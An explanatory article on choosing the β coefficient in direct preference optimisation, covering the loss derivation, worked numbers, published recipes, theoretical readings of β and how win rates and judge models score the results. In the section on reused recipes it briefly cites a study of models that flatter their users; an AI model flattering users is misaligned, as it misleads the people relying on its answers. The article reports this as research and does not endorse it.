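# Choosing the regularisation coefficient in direct preference optimisation, and measuring the models it produces

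## How DPO works, what β is, and how the trained models are scored

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers to instructions. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and adjusts the model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chat model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs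 neither step. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant of it.

DPO has a coefficient, β (beta), which sets the trade-off between fitting the preferences and staying close to the starting model. Developers mostly copy a published value or train several models with different values and keep the one that scores best. Judging a value of β therefore also requires knowing where the scores come from.

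### Pairs, preferences and distance

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used training library, gives a toy example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two replies, one of which a human preferred. Many newer datasets don't use human labels. For part of the preference data behind *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of open models, the developers had GPT-4.1 grade four answers to each prompt, then took the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Both kinds of label record which answer was preferred but not by how much.

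DPO measures change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began, usually the SFT model. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The log-ratio of an answer is its log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model. It is zero at the start of training, positive if the answer has become more likely, and negative if it has become less likely.

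To get from labels to a training objective, DPO borrows an assumption about how preferences arise. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and makes the chance of one answer beating another depend on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below depends on that.

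The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average log-ratio over answers drawn from the trained model, and it is zero only when the two models' distributions are identical. Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. If training shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

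### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model. The aim is to find the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term rewards good answers, and the second penalises moving away from the reference model, with β setting the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and because without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

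This objective has an exact solution. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over answers from π, both terms fit under one average, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a normaliser, the sum over every possible answer

Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

With its help the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and the distribution π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), minus log Z(x). The leftover term does not involve π, so only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide. The optimum is therefore

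π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and a smaller β makes the scaling steeper. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward higher by 1, the best model gives that answer 2.7 times the probability of the other at β = 1, 7.4 times at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1.

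As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute Z(x). The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward of an answer is β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference of two rewards, the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is the probability that the chosen answer wins, σ(βΔ), where the margin Δ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Training then maximises the probability of the labels in the dataset, which is the same as minimising

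loss = −log σ(βΔ),

averaged over the pairs. No reward model appears, and the model generates no text during training. The product βΔ is the implicit reward margin, which Hugging Face's software logs as training goes on.

Descriptions of β can sound contradictory. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a lower β as allowing more deviation from the starting model, which matches the derivation. Hugging Face's documentation calls β the strength of the preference signal, which seems to imply that a higher β allows more deviation. Both descriptions have a basis in the formula, because β weights the penalty for moving away from the starting model in the objective and also multiplies the margin in the loss, where it affects the size of each update.

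### One pair by hand

Suppose that, partway through training, the chosen answer in some pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The model is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin Δ is 2 − (−3) = 5.

With β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is −ln 0.62, about 0.47. With β = 0.5, the margin is 2.5, σ(2.5) is 0.92, and the loss is about 0.08.

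The second loss is a sixth of the first, even though the model is the same in both calculations and would write the same answers with the same probabilities. To bring the loss down to 0.08 at β = 0.1, training would have to raise Δ to 25. (At the start of training, Δ is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, whatever β is.) Losses computed with different values of β are therefore not directly comparable.

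A second reason to distrust the loss is that it doesn't show whether the model has become more likely to write the good answer. Log-ratios of −1 for the good answer and −6 for the rejected one also give a margin of 5, and so the same loss, although the model has become less likely to write either. Lambert describes DPO as typically lowering the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more.

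In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested choosing runs by their loss. For each of five model sizes, they picked the run with the lowest loss on pairs held out from training. Judged by chat quality, these picks averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 for the best available run to 1 for the worst. Loss was also unreliable among runs with the same β, where its agreement with overall benchmark results ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative across model sizes.

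### Sweeps, and the values in published recipes

A sweep chooses β using an outside score instead of the loss. The developer fixes the starting model and the preference data, trains one copy for each candidate β, scores each copy's answers to the same test prompts, and keeps the copy with the highest score. Because β interacts with the learning rate, which scales each update, a thorough sweep varies the two together.

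Mahadik and colleagues ran a large sweep on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their core grid crossed three learning rates with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and they extended it at some model sizes, up to β = 0.08 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Each run made one pass through about 259,000 preference pairs. The 18 settings at 4 billion parameters took 1,787 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, about a hundred per setting, and evaluation added another 723. The compute required limited them to one random seed per setting, so a small difference between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

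Many developers limit their hyperparameter search to save compute. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned the learning rate with β held at 0.2, then tuned β at the best learning rate and found that 0.2 was best by a modest margin. A search in that order tends to favour the starting β, because the learning rate has already been tuned for it. The *Olmo 3* developers swept the learning rate and the amount of preference data, but not β.

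The most common published value of β is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used it by default, but used 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, and said they had not meaningfully tuned β for that experiment. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, called 0.1 the typical setting. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* still uses it in its example command, as does *GAW-PO* (2026) in its DPO baseline. Other recent work stays within about a factor of ten of 0.1. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used 0.3 on four preference datasets. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 for its Mistral and OLMo models, but 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for Llama 3.1. Mahadik and colleagues got their best overall results at 0.01 for every model size on their main dataset, but that was the lowest value they tried, so the optimum may be lower.

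Some recipes use β = 5 with a length-normalised loss, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer before multiplying by β. Because of this division, β = 5 is not fifty times stricter than the usual 0.1. All three DPO models in *Olmo 3* use this loss and value. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes both the standard and length-normalised losses, and trains an OLMo 2 model with the length-normalised one at β = 5. When both answers have the same length, dividing the normalised β by that length gives the equivalent ordinary β. A normalised β of 5 is therefore equivalent to 5/500, or 0.01, when each answer has 500 tokens, and to 0.1 when each has 50. When the lengths differ, no single ordinary β is equivalent.

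Some papers also reuse another project's training recipe, with or without its β. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used the *Olmo 3* training set-up, including β = 5, to study models that flatter their users. *GAW-PO* followed the same model family's recipe for batch size, warm-up and number of passes, but ran DPO with β = 0.1. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which trained on data from the Tülu 3 project, searched over β values of 5 and 10.

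Papers also differ in what they call β. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service with coefficients of 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, but it reports their reciprocals as β, so a larger β means stronger pressure from the preferences. Its "β = 20" is a DPO coefficient of 0.05. A β copied from a paper is only safe to use with that paper's loss function and definition of β.

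### Win rates, judge models and Elo scores

Chat answers seldom have a single correct form, so most scores for DPO models come from comparing answers. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a named opponent, with ties usually counting as half a win. It depends on the opponent as well as the model. On summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues reported a win rate of about 61% for DPO and 57% for the reinforcement-learning method they compared it with, both against human-written reference summaries. For dialogue, they used the chosen reply in the dataset as the opponent. Win rates from different papers are comparable only if the opponent, prompts and judge all match.

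Human judging is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly prompt a language model, called a judge model, to compare or grade answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pairwise comparison, in which the judge model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, from single-answer grading, in which it scores one answer. For questions with a definite solution, such as maths problems, the prompt can include a correct answer to grade against.

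The wording of the judge's prompt can change win rates considerably. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO summaries with those of the reinforcement-learning model, using two prompts. When they asked which summary better covered the important points, DPO won 47% of the time. When they asked GPT-4 to consider concision as well, DPO won 54% of the time. Human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time, and the researchers used the second prompt for their main results.

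With many models to rank, a table of pairwise win rates becomes unwieldy, and an Elo score condenses it into one number per model. The name comes from chess ratings. The arithmetic is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the scores stretched onto a different scale: if model A leads model B by D points, its chance of winning a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 0 points gives an expected win rate of 50%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. In the sweep of β and learning rate by Mahadik and colleagues, the best and worst settings for the 4-billion-parameter model were about 295 points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst (1/(1 + 10^(−295/400)) ≈ 0.845). DPO improved the same model by 176 points over its SFT starting point, which corresponds to a 73.3% win rate. The gap between the best and worst settings was therefore larger than the gain from DPO, and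 the worst settings scored below the SFT model.

Four chat evaluations turn up again and again in DPO research.

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with stored answers from GPT-4. A judge model, also a version of GPT-4 in the standard set-up, picks the better answer to each prompt. Papers usually report the length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted for differences in answer length.

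Arena-Hard takes difficult prompts from crowdsourced conversations with chatbots. A judge model compares the evaluated model's answer to each prompt with a fixed baseline model's answer, and the score is the evaluated model's win rate.

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and extraction. Every question has a follow-up, such as an instruction to rewrite the previous answer with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 usually grades each answer out of ten without comparing it to another model's answer, though pairwise versions exist.

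Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, put their own question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, so there are no fixed prompts and no judge model. They learn which models they were using only after voting. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month in 2023, and its leaderboard turns votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale.

Papers that report scores on these benchmarks do not always follow the standard procedure. Mahadik and colleagues scored all their chat evaluations with two open-weight judge models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, and on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench they compared each model with its own SFT checkpoint. Their Elo scores come from comparisons with models in the LMArena pool, but a judge model, rather than human voters, picked the winners. These choices are reasonable for ranking the runs of one sweep, but they mean that the scores cannot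 be compared with those on a public leaderboard.

A sweep selects the setting with the best score, so flaws in the score affect the choice of β. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat evaluations combined, but five times higher on a set of static benchmarks, which are tests with fixed answers or rules, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science. β = 0.01 scored best on both, but it was at the edge of the grid, and the best values might have differed if the grid had extended further. Elsewhere, even a small change to the evaluation might change which β is chosen. When Rafailov and colleagues used two differently worded GPT-4 prompts, a win rate changed by seven points, and models trained with neighbouring values of β can easily differ by less than that.

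## What theory says β controls

Papers on DPO disagree about how β affects the model's distance from the reference model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of confident false answers, gives the usual account that a smaller β lets the model drift further away. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *SP2DPO* that a larger β pushes the model away more strongly. Both descriptions are true of the DPO loss, but at different points in training.

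The loss on one pair, −log σ(βΔ), is the same as log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its gradient with respect to the margin Δ is

−β × e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β σ(−βΔ).

The minus sign means gradient descent raises the margin. The size of the push is the product of two factors, which He and colleagues call scale and saturation. The scale factor is β itself. The saturation factor, σ(−βΔ), is the probability that the model in training gives to the wrong ordering of the two answers. It starts at one half, because Δ starts at zero, and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to prefer the right answer.

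A larger β gives stronger updates early in training, but its updates on each pair fade sooner as the margin grows. At the start of training, the gradient has size 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01. The two are equal at a margin of about 31. By a margin of 50, the sizes are 0.0007 and 0.0038, so the gradient for the smaller β is nearly six times as large.

Changing the learning rate, or multiplying a pair's loss by a weight, alters only the scale factor. He et al. prove that no fixed set of weights can reproduce the effect of giving different pairs different values of β. With the numbers above, the ratio between the two gradients is 10 at one margin and less than a fifth at another, so no fixed weight could match both.

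### Where training stops

If a pair has a single label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. How far the model moves then depends partly on when training effectively stops. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this with a tolerance τ. Once a pair's gradient falls below τ, further updates are negligible. The tolerance combines the effects of random noise in the updates, learning-rate decay and limited training length.

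Setting β σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, and so the margin at which a pair stops moving is

Δ* = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1).

The stopping margin is positive only when β is more than 2τ. At or below that value, the gradient's starting size, β/2, is already within the tolerance τ, so in this model nothing is learned. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Far above it, the 1/β factor dominates and the margin shrinks again, so the margin peaks in between. With v = β/τ − 1, the margin's derivative is zero where log v = 1 + 1/v, which happens at v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6τ, where the margin is about 0.28/τ.

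With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012. The stopping margin peaks at about 464 when β = 0.00276, then falls to about 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. The usual account, that a smaller β means more movement, holds only for β above the peak.

The peak depends on the learning rate as well as the loss, because τ depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's model, doubling the learning rate halves τ, which halves the β at which the trained model moves most and doubles the largest margin it can reach.

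Kruzhilov tested the formula by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 36,000 human-labelled preference pairs. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. They updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The first comparison used four values of β, with five random seeds each. Final KL divergence from the reference model, per token, was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002, and 0.54 at 0.01. At the first logged step, the gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β, so the gradient also scaled with β as expected.

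A denser sweep extended the range to 0.3, with one to five seeds per value. The table shows some of the results alongside the formula's stopping margin for τ = 0.0006.

| β | Stopping margin from the formula | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none (dead zone) | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | none (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
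| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The formula gets the shape of the curve right. Movement peaks between β = 0.0025 and 0.003 and then falls, until at β = 0.3 the model has hardly left the reference. But the formula describes the ceiling for a single idealised pair, and for most values of β the mean margin over real pairs was only about a quarter to a third of that ceiling. The model also moved in the dead zone, going further at β = 0.0005 than at 0.3. Kruzhilov estimated τ from this same sweep, so the position of the peak was fitted rather than predicted. The existence of a peak is better evidence for the theory, because the usual account of β gives no reason to expect one.

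A larger KL divergence from the reference model does not necessarily mean a better model. A KL divergence of 1.00 per token means that the tokens the trained model generated were typically about 2.7 times as likely under that model as under the reference model, which is a large change but not obviously a desirable one.

### How AdamW hides the effect

Language-model training mostly uses AdamW rather than plain SGD. AdamW divides the gradient for each weight by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. Since β multiplies both the gradient and this measure, it largely cancels, and the early advantage of a large β disappears.

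The cancellation is incomplete because AdamW adds a small constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸ in the PyTorch library, to avoid dividing by zero. Let m and v be the running averages of the gradient and its square with the factor β taken out. The step is then

learning rate × m / (√v + ε/β).

When β is small enough, ε/β dominates the denominator and the step becomes proportional to β again, as in SGD. Kruzhilov estimated that this effect halves the step at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ at the start of a Qwen3-4B run and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at the start of a run with Mamba-2, which has a different architecture. As the gradients grew, this threshold fell about fifteenfold in the Qwen3-4B run and several thousandfold in the Mamba-2 run. AdamW runs with β at or below 10⁻⁶ did stay close to the reference model, while a run at 0.001 clearly learned.

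Published recipes use a β of around 0.01 or more, roughly a thousand times above even the higher threshold. In that range, with AdamW, β should act mainly through the saturation factor, so a smaller β should allow more drift. *The Alignment Paradox* reports results consistent with this for Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on 3,000 preference pairs. The rate of confident false answers to about 22,000 questions was 7.16% at β = 0.2, 7.32% at 0.1 and 7.64% at 0.05. The rate rose as expected, but by only about half a percentage point for a fourfold reduction in β.

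### Why losses at different β are not comparable

The loss on a pair depends only on the product βΔ, which is why one model had two different losses in the previous section's worked example. It also means that two different models can have the same loss. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved twice as far on that pair.

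This matters because real runs tend towards such matching points under SGD. Each step raises the margin by an amount proportional to the learning rate times β times σ(−βΔ). If one run has half the β of another and double the learning rate, their margins grow by the same amount per step whenever their values of βΔ are equal. Both runs stall at about the same βΔ, so they finish with about the same loss but different margins.

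Kruzhilov trained such a pair of runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers graded by GPT-4, with four seeds each. After six passes through the data, the losses on held-out pairs were nearly equal, at 0.5210 for β = 0.01 and 0.5219 for β = 0.02, but the KL divergence per token was 0.81 for β = 0.01 and 0.28 for β = 0.02. Choosing the lower loss would have selected β = 0.01, although its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge model, was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for β = 0.02.

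A similar pair on HelpSteer3 differed about tenfold in KL divergence, again with nearly equal losses. On the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, validation losses differed by up to 0.03, so the match is only a tendency. Very small values of β also make the loss misleading, because they keep βΔ near zero and the loss near its starting value of 0.69 even when the model has changed substantially.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and shift it so that it starts at zero:

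centred-softplus loss = (1/β) × log((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2).

For any fixed positive β, dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant leaves the best model unchanged. But the gradient becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at size one half for every β, so the learning rate sets the step size and β sets only how soon a pair saturates. The same stopping argument now gives a margin of (1/β) × log((1 − τ)/τ), which rises as β falls, with no dead zone or peak. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes the straight line −Δ/2, on which no pair ever saturates. Kruzhilov found training with this linear loss less stable.

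The new loss only reparameterises DPO, so it should not by itself produce better models. With SGD, running it at β times the original learning rate should reproduce ordinary DPO. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, length-controlled win rates averaged 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the centred version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The centred training loss differs by about a factor of two between the two UltraFeedback runs, but it is lower for the run at β = 0.01, which had the lower win rate. The centred loss shows how far a model has moved, so a developer can use it to catch a run that has gone much further than intended, but not to find the β that gives the best answers. The sweeps covered later address whether any held-out loss can guide that choice.

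### β as the price of a KL budget

Knowing what β does is not the same as knowing what it should be. One route to a value starts by treating the distance from the reference model as a budget. Instead of penalising KL divergence, as Rafailov and colleagues do, one can fix a limit K and look for the highest average reward among models whose divergence is no more than K. The standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise

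average reward − β × (KL divergence − K),

where β is now a Lagrange multiplier, a price per unit of divergence. For a given β the term with K is a constant, so the solution is the same reweighted reference model as in the derivation of DPO. The remaining step is to find the β at which the solution spends exactly the budget. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a derivation of this kind. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) reaches the same form of solution for models in which each token depends on the previous one, though its β multiplies the reward and is therefore the reciprocal of DPO's. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the budget reading to DPO itself, and argue that one β for every pair may be a poor choice.

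In the two-answer example from the previous section, the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half, and moving to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of 0.37. Suppose that is the largest divergence allowed. The best model's odds are e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards, so odds of 9 to 1 require gap/β = 2.2. The right β is then 0.46 if the gap is 1 and 0.91 if the gap is 2. The same limit on divergence therefore requires a larger β when the rewards are more spread out.

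*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) offers a formula that makes this dependence explicit:

best β = √(variance of the reward under the reference model / 2η),

where η is the size of the region around the reference model that training may search. This is in effect a KL budget, and the formula is an approximation that works best when the budget is small. In the example with a gap of 1, the variance is 0.25, and the formula gives 0.58 where the exact answer is 0.46.

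The paper argues that a noisier starting model needs a wider search, and hence a larger η and a smaller β. Its experiment supports the direction of this effect, since mixing more rejected answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, with the preference pairs unchanged, lowered the β that worked best. This helps someone who already has a good β for one model and is moving to a worse one. It doesn't provide the first value, because the formula requires the variance of an unobserved reward and a budget that the practitioner has to choose.

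One practical advantage of the budget is that developers can estimate a trained model's KL divergence by sampling from it. But β alone does not determine that divergence. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the divergence also depended on the learning rate, and the mathematics of the budget describes the ideal solution rather than the model that training produces. Controllers, which a later section covers, address this by measuring divergence during training and adjusting β to match a target, but developers still have to choose the target.

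### β as a measure of label noise

β can also be interpreted as the inverse temperature of a classifier. Lee and colleagues point out that DPO trains a classifier to predict which answer labellers prefer, and that β sets how sharply the predicted probability responds to the margin. If the human or model labellers are inconsistent, the classifier's predictions should be less sharp.

Kruzhilov adds a noise scale s to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of one answer beating another is σ(reward gap / s). Repeating the DPO derivation with this term gives a DPO coefficient of λ/s, where λ is the weight on KL divergence in the original objective. The usual derivation assumes that s is 1, so it uses β for both λ and the DPO coefficient.

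Suppose λ is 0.1 and two answers differ in reward by 1. The ideal margin is 1/0.1 = 10. With s = 1, labellers prefer the better answer 73% of the time, and DPO with β = 0.1 fits that rate at a margin of 10. With s = 2, they prefer it only 62% of the time, and DPO with the same β fits that rate at a margin of 5, half the ideal. Lowering β to 0.05 restores the margin to 10.

So on this account noisier labels call for a smaller β, even though a smaller β usually means trusting the data more. This is because the account assumes noise that affects close comparisons and leaves clear ones mostly intact. Other kinds of noise behave differently. *ROPO* (2024) analyses labels that flip at random, at the same rate for every pair. If the true chance of preferring an answer is P and the flip rate is e, the model that minimises the DPO loss predicts P + (1 − 2P)e. With 10% of labels flipped, a true preference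 of 60% becomes 58%, one of 90% becomes 82%, and one of 99% becomes about 89%. To recover the original margins, β would have to fall by about a fifth for the first pair, a third for the second and more than half for the third, so no single β corrects all three.

To use this reading, a developer would need to know λ and the kind and amount of noise in the labels in advance. With only one label per pair, a developer cannot tell a small reward gap from a noisy labeller, and Kruzhilov notes that the DPO loss involves only the ratio of λ to s. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the true distribution of preferences is out of reach in practice, and that collecting more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. Repeated labels on a sample of pairs would at least show how often labellers disagree, but most preference datasets record one label per pair.

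### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, dispute an assumption behind both of those readings, that some value of β would work if one knew enough to find it. They are concerned about over-optimisation, in which the model moves towards answers that the preference data hardly covers, where the learned reward is wrong. True quality then falls while the training objective improves.

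A KL penalty only weakly limits how much the model can raise the probability of a single answer. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best model under the penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is the factor of about 22,000 from the previous section. Huang and colleagues add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the squared difference between the trained and reference models' probabilities and so penalises large increases much more heavily. This lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 for the same values.

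Their illustration has a single prompt and four possible answers. The reference model assigns probability 1/2 to a safe answer with a reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of preference pairs. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, with a reward of 0. A fourth answer, also worthless, has the remaining probability. At these probabilities, there is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The learner then cannot tell which of the two is excellent and may guess wrong.

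If n = 10 and the guess is wrong, the ideal DPO model at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare answer about 94% of its probability. Its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the untrained reference model. Adding the chi-squared penalty at the same β reduces the worthless answer's probability to 26% and raises the average true reward to 0.36. The learned reward is equally wrong in both cases, but the penalty reduces its effect on the model's probabilities.

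This simple example shows DPO failing only for β up to 1/(2 log n), about 0.22 when n is 10, and a larger β would prevent the failure. To show that no β works, Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction, in which a β large enough to prevent over-optimisation keeps the model too close to the reference to learn what the data does support. This worst case, designed to make DPO fail, proves that tuning β is not always enough, but it does not show how often real preference data looks like that.

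Their algorithm, χPO, needs only a small change to the DPO loss. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two models, χPO uses that logarithm plus the ratio itself, and it also caps extreme values. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts, with a model of 1 billion parameters, three seeds and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, a common set-up for DPO, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO 55.8%, a difference well within the noise. After four passes at the same β, χPO had a win rate of 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At β = 0.005 and one pass, χPO had 50.6% and DPO 14.7%.

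The same β does not impose the same restraint in the two losses, so the last comparison is not quite like for like. The experiment still supports the claim that a badly chosen β, or overlong training, harms χPO much less than DPO. At a sensible setting, χPO gained little or nothing over DPO, and Huang and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

χPO also has a β of its own, and the theory comes closer to naming a value for it than for DPO's. Let C stand for how poorly the data covers the model one hopes to match, measured as the average ratio of that model's probabilities to the reference model's. In the example, C is 2 for a model that always gives the safe answer and 2n for one that always gives the excellent answer. Let s² now stand for the squared error of the learned reward on answers typical of the reference model. Up to constants, the shortfall in true reward is at most

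s√C + βC + s²/β.

The second term is the harm from too much caution, and the third is the harm from over-optimisation. They balance at β = s/√C. Since s² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, quadrupling the data halves this β.

That rule only helps to rescale a β that already works. The constants in the full bound grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the bound can't be used in practice to calculate β. The proof also assumes that both answers in each pair came from the reference model, whereas UltraFeedback, for example, collected its answers from several other models. C depends on the model one hopes to match, which is unknown before training. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n without knowing C gives a weaker guarantee, with C in place of √C in the bound. Huang and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, a single β achieves the better guarantee against every target at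 once, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear how to select that value from data.

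## What theory says a win rate can measure

No theory gives a value of β in advance, so the choice depends on a score computed after training. The loss and the KL divergence are both unsuitable, and the usual score is a win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that, if preference data is all one has, some form of win rate is the only score that respects both the preferences and how often the model gives each answer.

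### Two conditions on a score

The first condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have a fixed answer to it. The model's score must then be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that raters prefer its answer to the opponent's, such as the probability itself.

The second condition, prevalence-consistency, requires a mixture's score to be the weighted average of its components' scores. If a model behaves like model 1 in 70% of cases and like model 2 in the other 30%, its score must be 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

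Together these leave little freedom. Any model is a mixture of models that each always give one answer, and the first condition fixes the scores of those, apart from the choice of h. The second condition then forces the overall score to be

average of h(P(y beats y₀)) over prompts, the model's answers y and the opponent's answers y₀.

If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath call the general form an h-win rate.

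Suppose a prompt has an excellent, a plain and a poor answer, and the opponent always gives the plain one. Raters prefer the excellent answer to the plain one 80% of the time, and the poor answer to the plain one 2% of the time. An uneven model that gives the excellent answer 70% of the time and the poor one 30% of the time has a win rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 56.6%. A steady model that always gives the plain answer has a win rate of 50%.

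The choice of h can reverse that order. If h is the log-odds of winning, the steady model scores 0 and the uneven model scores 0.7 × ln 4 − 0.3 × ln 49, or about −0.20, because the log-odds of a near-certain defeat are very negative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-odds equals the difference in average reward, so RLHF's reward term is also an h-win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under Bradley–Terry, a model that puts all its probability on the best answers maximises every h-win rate at once. The runs in a sweep don't reach that optimum, so two h-win rates can still rank them differently.

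The mixture rule also excludes some scores that a developer might reasonably want, such as the quality of a model's worst answer. A model that is excellent half the time and poor the other half would score as poor on that measure, but the rule requires a score halfway between the two.

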